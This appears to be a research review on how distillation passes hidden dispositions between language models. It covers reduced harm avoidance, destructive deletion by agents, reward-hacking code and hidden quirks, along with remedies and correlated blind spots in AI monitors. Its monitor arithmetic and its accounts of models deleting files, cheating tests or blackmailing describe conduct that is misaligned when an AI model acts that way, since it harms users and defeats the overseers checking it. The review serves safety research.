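The 28-point gap for Qwen2.5 is the largest of three training runs. The other two gave 19 and 23 points, and Granite's three runs gave between 17 and 24. The effect is therefore consistent with the Qwen3 teachers, but a little smaller than the table implies.

Students of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher did not become significantly more willing to cause harm than they were before training, and Ministral became less willing. But the control students' harm avoidance rose by 10 to 21 points, and the harm-accepting teacher's students missed much or all of that rise. A developer who compared each student only with its earlier self would not have seen this effect.

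Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker, and it was absent in Granite. The two altered Mistral teachers were 27 points apart, nearly as far apart as the Qwen3 teachers, so the smaller gap can't explain much of the difference in transfer. Tang and Yen did not find the cause.

The students' results on two tests of refusing harmful requests followed no consistent order. These results are weak evidence about whether refusals transfer, because the altered teachers hardly differed on those tests.

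### On-policy scoring

On-policy distillation from the Qwen3 teachers also transferred the disposition. Harm avoidance averaged 28.4% in Qwen2.5 students scored by the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% in those scored by the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are less than half the size of those in the table, but they went in the same direction in all six pairs of runs. Granite's science scores fell, so it acquired the disposition without any gain in skill.

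Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that the choice of training prompts strongly affects how much of a teacher's misalignment passes to its students in this way. Their teachers had learned to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice, and shared a base model with their students. Before training, Llama students gave misaligned answers to 7% of test requests. The rate rose to 67% after on-policy training on varied everyday requests, but to only 25% after training on mathematics problems. Training on science questions may therefore pass on less of a teacher's disposition than training on general chat.

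### Masking the positions where the teachers differ

Tang and Yen next looked at the divergence tokens between the two altered teachers, which made up about 2% of the teachers' text. They trained some new students with these positions left out of the loss, and others with the same number of random positions left out.

| Positions left out | Gap in harm avoidance, Qwen2.5 | Gap in harm avoidance, Granite |
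|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 59% of the gap in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5, with no significant change in science scores. The Granite result is more convincing, because Qwen2.5's gap varied by up to 9 points between ordinary training runs and its drop of 8 points could partly be chance.

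The most frequent divergence tokens were ordinary words and symbols, such as "the" and the dollar signs around formulas. But the words that differed most between the teachers offer a clue about the signal. They include "spread", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. Each word appears in some form in the endings its teacher was trained on, such as "round the risk down" and "hold the change". Fine-tuning seems to have made each teacher overuse the vocabulary of its 22 sentences, even in science answers. A student from another family may already associate some of these words with caution or its absence, which could help explain why the transfer did not need a shared base model. Tang and Yen don't draw this conclusion, and it doesn't explain the part of the gap that remained after masking.

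### Rewriting and later safety training

The effect persisted after paraphrasing. Before any distillation, each of the three student models paraphrased the Qwen3 teachers' answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. However, the paraphrases were fairly close to the originals. When Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, over 90% of the words from divergence positions reappeared, and almost two thirds were still divergence tokens.

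The rewriter also had its own influence. Training on the unaltered teacher's answers raised Qwen2.5's harm avoidance by 10 points, but training on Ministral's rewrites of those answers lowered it by 14.5 points. Of the student models, Ministral accepted harm most often before training.

Tang and Yen then gave further safety training to students of the harm-accepting teacher and to control students. Preference training on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers raised harm avoidance in all of them. In Granite, harm avoidance rose from 28% to 66% for the harm-accepting teacher's student and from 45% to 73% for the control student, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 7. In Qwen2.5, the gap narrowed only from 15 points to 13. Preference pairs written to resemble ManagerBench closed no more of the gap.

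Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers from the same dataset lowered harm avoidance to between 3 and 8% in all four students and made them comply with far more harmful requests. The researchers offer no explanation.

### Agents that delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a simpler disposition, readiness to delete things. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right action. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless jobs, such as generating reports, and they filtered out every plan containing a word like "delete" or "remove".

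The researchers tested students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. A Llama student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% before training. The best control student, whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions, did so 6.9% of the time. In a simulation that carried out the actions, 34% of the student's attempts destroyed something, compared with 11% for that control student.

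The evidence that this transfers between model families is much weaker. A Qwen2.5 student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, but its three training runs gave 35%, 4% and 37%. There was no Qwen control student, and training on harmless plans alone had raised the Llama student's rate by 6 to 15 points. In a separate test of only 20 tasks, the Qwen student picked up the teacher's tendency to use one particular shell command first, doing so in 45% of cases, up from none. That test also lacked a Qwen control.

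The filter may have passed on some of the teacher's bias. It discarded between 39 and 84% of the Llama teacher's plans, so which tasks survived could reflect that bias even if every remaining plan was harmless. With larger models, the bias still passed to the students when the filter kept most of the plans, so the transfer did not require heavy filtering. When a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, the students chose it in only 0 to 3% of attempts in nearly every setting.

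### Losses that nobody intended

An ordinary teacher might also weaken a student's truthfulness or ethical judgement by accident, but the evidence for this is thin. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers, such as DeepSeek's R1 students, with ordinary assistants from the same families. On short questions about whether an action is wrong, the distilled models were right 52.5% of the time and the assistants 59.1%. The distilled models also refused to answer 32% of these harmless questions, compared with 0.5% for the assistants, and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often. But when the prompt showed examples of refusing to share private information, they leaked it in only 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the assistants.

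These differences don't show that R1 has poor judgement and passed it on. Kini and colleagues do not report R1's own scores, and at least some of R1's students started from base models, not from assistants. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student with a Llama base model instead, and found that the student rejected harm and stressed honesty more. The same distillation can therefore appear to worsen or improve a model's moral priorities, depending on which model the student is compared with.

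Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) say in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that distillation made small GPT-2 and Qwen students less truthful and worse at ethical judgement. They suggest this happens because the training text seldom covers truthfulness or ethics and small students favour more common patterns. This is plausible, but they publish no teacher scores, so we can't tell from their results how much the students lost.

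### Does a shift in test choices amount to a value?

A value should guide choices across different situations and hold up under some pressure. The gap between Tang and Yen's students meets part of this standard because it appeared across more than a thousand scenarios and in every repeated run. But small changes in wording can shift the same choices just as much. Before training, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 17% of scenarios when it answered immediately and in 35% when it reasoned first. Simhi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to make sure it achieved its goal because "nothing else matters", and its harm avoidance fell from 56% to 1%. Deceptive answers seem similarly fragile. According to *Think Before You Lie* (2026), slight changes to a model's input or internal activity easily turn them into honest ones.

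The control scenarios raise a more basic doubt about whether the students learned to care more or less about people. If they had, the choice of teacher should have mattered more when people were at risk than when only objects were. Converting the percentages into odds makes the two sets of scenarios comparable. In Qwen2.5, the odds of choosing the cautious option were 3.2 times as high with the harm-avoiding teacher as with the harm-accepting one when people were at risk, and 3.4 times as high when only objects were. The figures were 2.7 and 2.9 for Granite, and 2.2 and 2.3 for Ministral. The students seem to have learned how cautious to be in general, with no special concern for people. The object figures rest on fairly few cautious choices, but all three students show the same pattern.

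Results are mixed on another test, PropensityBench, which gives a model a legitimate tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that would work. Granite used the harmful tool in 75% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 68% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. This difference mostly disappears if unfinished attempts count as failures. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 11% and 4%, and they differed largely because the harm-avoiding teacher's student seldom used any tool. Tang and Yen usually write "disposition", which fits this evidence better than "value".

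### From altered teachers to ordinary ones

Altered teachers allow a clean experiment because they differ in little except the trait under study. But these teachers were trained on sentences that closely resemble the test. Several of those sentences concern hard-to-trace harm, common industry practice or the model's own continued use, all of which ManagerBench uses as sources of pressure. An ordinary model's priorities come from much broader training and may not affect its science answers in the same way.

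Tang and Yen's data allow a rough comparison of two ordinary teachers. The unaltered Qwen3 model avoided harm 14 points more often than the unaltered Mistral model. Students of Qwen3 also avoided harm more often than students of Mistral, by 19 points when the student was Qwen2.5 and about 14 when it was Ministral or Granite. The transfer ratios are therefore 1 or more, even though nobody had planted a disposition in either teacher. The comparison is loose because the two teachers wrote differently and their training sets may not have contained the same questions.

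An ordinary teacher model's harm-avoidance score is a poor predictor of its students' scores. The unaltered Mistral model avoided harm in 37% of scenarios, compared with 35% for Qwen2.5 before training. Yet training on Mistral's science answers lowered Qwen2.5's rate to 27%.

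## Training students on skill without the unwanted traits

A developer who trains a student on science answers usually wants it to learn only the science. The remedies described so far all have limitations. Deleting faulty examples often fails, and replacing them requires guessing which kind matters. Masking divergence tokens only partly worked, as did later preference training. CTGT's student was free of censorship, but it had trained on very narrow data. Other methods change the instructions in the training prompts, the student's starting weights or the teacher itself.

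### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

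An invented example shows why this might work. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 2% before training. Each Spanish example then pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.98, the gap between 2% and 100%. If the instruction alone raises the probability to 97%, the strength falls to 0.03, so training does little to change the model's general habits. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so training pushes the model toward them as strongly as before.

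Tan and colleagues also tried the method on subliminal learning, though they call the results preliminary. A student trained on number lists from an owl-loving GPT-4.1 named owls 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding "You really love owls" to the training prompts prevented the rise. An instruction to hate owls also prevented it, but an instruction to love birds did not. The researchers suspect that training had mainly made the word "owl" more salient to the student, rather than giving it a preference for owls.

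Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had the same idea independently and adopted Tan's name for it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a Qwen base model on programs that cheat by passing the one visible test and failing all others. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned to write valid code and follow the task format.

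Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the trait before training. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did this predicted how well it would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen base model, no instruction produced any cheating before training, yet the method still worked, which the simple account above doesn't explain. Changing a single word can also make a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a student's tendency to agree with wrong answers far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

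Training with the instruction usually reduced skill little, if at all. Tan and colleagues found no significant difference on two knowledge tests between models trained with and without it, and Wichers and colleagues saw small losses on one mathematics task.

### Traits that come back

The larger problem is that the student may learn to show the trait in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which tends to make a model malicious in general, and inoculated them with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well by default, but some of the malice returned under the prompt "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found strong effects of this kind and warns that even broad tests can miss them if the tests contain no cues from the training data. It also says Anthropic reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75 to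 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using the method to train Claude. The study leaves open why inoculation worked so well there.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a selective form of inoculation that aims to narrow the accidental triggers and preserve wanted traits. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation earlier in training and marks the bad behaviour with an invented token. However, every prompt containing the token still raised misalignment, and often even a prompt that negated the instruction did.

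Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a small set of added weights. They train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze them and keep them attached while a second set learns the task. Afterwards they discard the first set. This also works for things a model can't or won't do on request. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher, and the students learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher. An ordinary inoculation prompt failed because the model could not use the cipher when asked. The simplest version of the adapters also left fewer accidental triggers. But the versions that kept more of the wanted trait suppressed the unwanted one less. Across nine experiments, the margins of error were too wide to determine how much the method improves on prompting.

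### A test with a stronger teacher

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested inoculation in a setting closer to commercial distillation. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a hidden instruction to love owls, wolves or elephants. The student, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was larger but worse at mathematics. It trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary chat prompts and competition problems, filtered to remove visible references to the animal.

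Inoculation preserved the gains in mathematics, but it worked only when the instruction came close to naming the preference. Telling the student that it loved animals in general was not enough. This seriously limits the method, because a developer who copies a commercial model rarely knows which of its traits to name.

Other changes to the data needed no such knowledge. The table gives averages over the three animals.

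| Training data | Names the teacher's animal | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a small set of examples worked best. Prasanna and colleagues think the student memorizes the wording instead of learning the faint signal behind it, which fits Feng and colleagues' results with repeated number lists. The mathematics result is also believable, since a Qwen model learned a lot from R1's answers to only 920 problems. But other students kept improving as the number of different traces grew, so a developer who wants the highest scores may be unwilling to discard 15 of every 16 examples.

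Paraphrasing the answers reduced the student's mathematical skill more because it replaced the teacher's reasoning with the student's own, which tended to be shorter. Mixing in some of the student's own answers reduced both the preference and the mathematical skill.

The trait in all these tests was a preference for a particular animal. It passed between different base models, so faint associations in the text may have carried it. The results might differ for a trait such as a tendency to hide mistakes.

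### Finding the trait in the weights

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the unknown trait in the student's weights. They train on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting weight changes. The skills vary with the dataset, but the trait should push the weights in the same direction each time. Amplifying that direction shows what the trait is, and removing the direction suppresses the trait with almost no effect on task performance.

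The method recovered animal preferences without labels. It assumes that teacher and student share a base model, so it doesn't apply to most copying between companies. A real teacher also has many consistent habits, and the method would need to distinguish the welcome ones from the unwanted ones. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a training penalty that limits a student's drift towards a trait while preserving its performance.

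### Distilling a model after unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove a skill, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. Unlearning methods train a model to do badly on text that requires the skill and well on everything else. The skill usually returns after a few steps of further training.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model trained to behave as if it lacked a skill can still relearn it quickly. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A student that had started from random weights and matched the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as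 the English-only model.

The researchers next used ordinary unlearning to suppress the Korean in a bilingual model, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student kept the English and was far slower than its teacher to relearn Korean. In some runs, it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. The same approach removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, though it worked less well when the unlearning had damaged the teacher's addition.

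Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of its teacher, and with $\alpha = 1$ nothing of the teacher's weights remains. More damage made the skill harder to restore but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

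The method did less well at removing dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model. It made the knowledge harder to restore but lowered the MMLU score by about 5% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining.

Other researchers train the existing model instead of starting with a new one. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave like a copy of itself that has instructions to withhold certain knowledge. When a user said to ignore earlier instructions, the trained model still withheld the knowledge, but the copy revealed it. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model to match an altered version of its own probabilities. It reports that the result resists brief retraining, which is unexpected given Lee and colleagues' results.

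### Can a student inherit an ability its teacher never shows?

Lee and colleagues' students learned from the teacher's behavior and did not pick up its hidden Korean, but undisplayed abilities can pass to a student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. The teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions, and a filter removed anything about counting or spelling. A student with the same base model reached 44.1% after training on the answers, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. The transfer ratio, which is the student's gain over the control divided by the teacher's gain, was about 0.25. Training only the attention layers of both models, the parts that relate tokens to each other, raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%.

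A student also partly learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which it could not do at all before. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for its teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, because with text alone it learned only the answer format.

The shared base model probably explains most of the disagreement. The Nemotron model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control student. Lee and colleagues' student started with random weights, so it shared even less with its teacher. But their teacher had also learned to do badly at Korean, and the student's training text included examples of it doing badly. The letter-counting teacher's answers didn't show whether it could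 count letters.

Prasanna and colleagues saw a similar pattern with hidden quirks. Their teachers were 14 versions of a Llama model, each trained to deny its quirk. When asked directly, the teachers admitted the quirk 22% of the time on average. Students with the same base model, trained on the teachers' ordinary chat answers, admitted it up to 65% of the time. Smaller Llama students with a different base model did so 18% of the time.

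Starting from fresh weights is therefore the safest choice for a developer who wants to avoid hidden abilities, and reusing the teacher's base model is the riskiest. An unrelated base model falls in between, because it may have learned the unwanted skill during its own pretraining.

### Repair after distillation

A company that downloads a finished student can't change how it was trained. Shubham and colleagues propose a repair for this situation. It needs pairs of good and bad answers, such as the true and the popular origin of fortune cookies (San Francisco and China), and a sample of general text to stand in for the missing training data. With $g$ as the direction that most increases the loss on the pairs, the method makes a single change to the weights:

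$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's output on the general text. The update in effect divides by $G$, which keeps the step small in directions that would disturb what the student already does well. The parameter $\beta$ sets the step size, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

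The repair improved a log-odds score, which compares the model's probabilities for good and bad answers, by 5.3 to 8.6% for ethics and 1.6 to 6.1% for truthfulness. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.56%, and usually by under 1%.

The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting score. In the largest GPT-2 student, the ethics score fell from −3.51 to −3.81 and the truthfulness score from 6.29 to 5.99. Both improved by 0.30, but this counts as a gain of 8.6% for ethics and 4.8% for truthfulness. A shift of 0.30 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.35, which may not change what the model writes. Shubham and colleagues leave tests of open-ended answers to future work.

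The students were also old and small, with at most 760 million parameters for GPT-2 and 1.2 billion for Qwen. The researchers compared each repaired model only with its unrepaired version, so the results don't show whether the repair works better than ordinary preference training.

### Self-distillation

The surest way to avoid an outside teacher's traits is self-distillation, which in its simplest form trains a model on its own answers. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) warns that this can reinforce the model's existing errors and stylistic habits. Many methods that work well therefore add an outside check, such as running the code or comparing the answer with a known one.

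A newer form uses one model in two roles, as *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes. As the student, the model sees only the problem $x$. As the teacher, it also sees some help $c$, such as the correct answer or a worked solution. The student attempts the problem, and the better-informed copy scores each token:

$$L_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_S(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}$$

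This is the on-policy loss, with the outside teacher replaced by a copy of the student that has seen the solution. If the student gives a wrong step a probability of 60% and the copy gives it 5%, the penalty is log 12, or about 2.5. Training treats the copy's probability as fixed.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that scoring the student's own attempts this way works much better than training the student on text the informed copy wrote. But *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) describes cases where performance gets worse late in training as the copy's feedback becomes less useful.

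Without outside help, the model also can't learn what it fails to understand even when given the solution. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhao, 2026) offers a compromise in which a stronger model writes the worked solution and a copy of the student does the scoring. The stronger model can be closed, since the method needs only its text. The student never trains directly on that text, which should weaken the transfer of the stronger model's habits. Some may still transfer, because the copy has just read the text and may favour similar wording.

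Self-distillation also does not remove traits the model already has. These can include traits inherited from other models, for example if its base was pretrained on ChatGPT's answers or an earlier round of training copied Claude.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Stage | What the developer needs | Evidence on unwanted traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Student's training | Control of the prompts and a description of the trait | Good for visible traits, but they can return; only animal preferences in distillation |
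| Inoculation adapters | Before and during the student's training | Student's weights and examples of the trait | Promising, with wide margins of error |
| Repeating fewer examples | Student's training | Teacher's text | One study of animal preferences |
| Removing a shared direction | After training on several datasets | Student's weights and a shared base model | Animal preferences only |
| Distilling after unlearning | Before and during distillation | Teacher's weights, much text and computing power | Strong for skills in small models, mixed in a larger one |
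| Repair | After distillation | Student's weights, answer pairs and general text | Weak |
| Self-distillation | Student's training | Student's probabilities and correct answers or feedback | Mostly indirect, since the studies above concern skill |

A company copying a closed model can't make the teacher unlearn anything or count on sharing its base model. It can still repeat fewer examples, inoculate against the traits it knows about and use the outside model only for worked solutions. Prasanna and colleagues suggest combining methods, which seems sensible because the company can reduce repetition without knowing which trait to prevent, as inoculation requires. The combination would need testing on a more serious trait than a preference for owls, using both neutral prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

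## What inheritance means for correlated misalignment

If several companies train their models to imitate one popular model, those models may all inherit its faults as well as its skills. This can lead to correlated misalignment, where many AI systems have the same harmful tendency because of a shared cause. It is most serious for safety plans that rely on AI systems to catch each other's misbehaviour.

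### The case for many systems checking one another

Optimists expect rival developers to build many AI systems, so that if one lies or sabotages its work, the others will have no reason to cover for it. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* calls this "AI checks and balances" and recommends using systems with different capabilities and incentives.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies the argument to systems far more capable than people. In a passage that *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints, he argues that collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous and as their knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. His examples are auditors, competitors and red teams (testers who try to make a system fail). He concludes that people could safely use even superintelligent systems to work on AI safety.

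The argument for having AIs check each other needs them to fail reasonably independently. *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, a forum post that proposes several powerful AI guardians watching each other, requires developers to train the guardians "fully separately". Guardians that had all trained on one model's answers would not meet this condition. A blog post, *"Redundant" AI alignment*, assumes independence in a simple mathematical model by drawing each AI's capability separately. Even with that assumption, its author's summary on LessWrong, *redundant ai alignment*, concludes that mutual checking would probably help at first but less over time.

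### Three monitors with one blind spot

Suppose three monitors check an AI agent's actions, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that the monitors inherited a defect that makes them all overlook the same 5% of harmful actions. Each still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the rest. The share that gets past all three is

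$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.05$$

This is about 5%, or 50 times as much as before. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the difference, and adding a tenth monitor with the same defect would not help.

An agent that attempted 20 harmful actions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past these monitors, compared with 2% if their misses were independent. But the monitors would still catch about 19 of the 20, so people would probably find out. The defect is most dangerous when one missed action can do lasting damage, or when the agent has the same defect and tends to choose the actions the monitors miss.

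Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, whose misses have correlation $\rho$:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Any two monitors in the example both miss 5.3% of harmful actions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. With the same miss rates and correlations, all three could miss together on anywhere from 0.5% to 5.3% of harmful actions, depending on how much the actions missed by each pair overlap.

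*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this problem is general and reports an example. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. A wrong answer key or an overly strict grading program would also make every model fail a problem, and even a few such cases among the 17 would noticeably inflate the 5.2% figure.

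### How a shared teacher could create the defect

Suppose that a popular model tends to accept small risks to people to reach a goal. One company trains an agent on its answers, and two others train monitors on them. The agent and monitors could inherit this tolerance for risk even if the answers never discuss risk, since Tang and Yen's student models picked up different levels of harm avoidance from science answers, without sharing a base model with their teachers. The agent then takes a dangerous shortcut, and the monitors approve it because they have the same tolerance. The popular model could have a similar effect as a grader. If several companies used it to score their models' answers, none of those models would learn to avoid a fault that the grader failed to penalize.

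Tendencies to blackmail and to show distress have also passed between model families. Preferences hidden in number lists usually pass from teacher to student only when the two share a base model, so that route matters more for systems built on the same downloadable model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that distillation can also make the weaknesses in models' safeguards more alike, even when the student trains on harmless answers.

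Models can share a fault for other reasons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text, distil or fine-tune from common base models, and evaluate on the same tests. It therefore treats the fact that two models come from different vendors as weak evidence that they are independent. The table compares a shared teacher with two other causes of shared faults.

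| Cause | How several models get the fault | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared teacher | They train on one model's answers or grades | Using a different teacher |
| Shared pretraining text | They learn it from the same web pages and books | Changing that text, or correcting the fault later |
| Similar training methods | Each developer's training rewards it separately | Changing what the training rewards |

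The first two causes overlap when chatbots' answers end up in other companies' pretraining text.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that pretraining is the main reason a model gives much the same answer every time to an open-ended question. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other subjects, and asked it for metaphors about time, hope and three other topics. For most of these topics, the model clearly favoured certain metaphors, such as time as a river, although none of those metaphors were in the training set. Adding one example of a favoured metaphor to the training set made the model use it much more often, but adding one odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

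The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their results don't fully support this, since the model learned an odd metaphor about time after seeing it five to seven times, and a student model may see a teacher's habit thousands of times. The study also compared one model's answers with each other, not with answers from other companies' models.

### How often models make the same mistakes

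Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Ordinary distillation is unlikely to produce such close agreement, so the models may share more than training text.

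Voting doesn't solve the problem of models making the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something closer to the three monitors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their judgements with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

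$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But the effective number of judges was also about 2 on a test with clearer right answers.

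Models with nothing in common can still make the same error when a wrong answer is plausible. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates the effect of shared origin from that of task difficulty. Copies of the most accurate model in the study failed together more often than task difficulty explained. Mixing different models removed that excess, but not the failures due to difficulty.

Better models may also be less independent of each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this similarity. The researchers compared only models from different developers to keep distillation from distorting the result, but this doesn't rule out distillation between companies.

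### How much common ancestry matters

If common ancestry caused most shared errors, models from the same family should have much more strongly correlated errors than models from different families. The table shows the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
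| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims (first method) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims (second method) | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The differences are small compared with the correlations between unrelated families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate unknown quantities and found no clear family difference.

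Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps little. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, then by the formula both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured this joint rate using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity, and found 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With their second kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs within a family.

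However, these studies group models by developer, not by teacher. A model that another company trained on Claude's answers counts as belonging to a different family from Claude, so copying between companies would raise the figures in the right-hand column and shrink the gap. The small differences could mean that ancestry matters little, or that this grouping hides much of its effect.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use compression to measure how similar models' text is. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers with similar structure compress better together. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts this way. Pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the correlation was modest (−0.22).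 Groups of five models chosen for diversity made about a tenth fewer errors by majority vote than other groups of equal ability. Students copy their teachers' sentence patterns, so distillation might reduce this kind of diversity, but Tieman and Markou did not test that.

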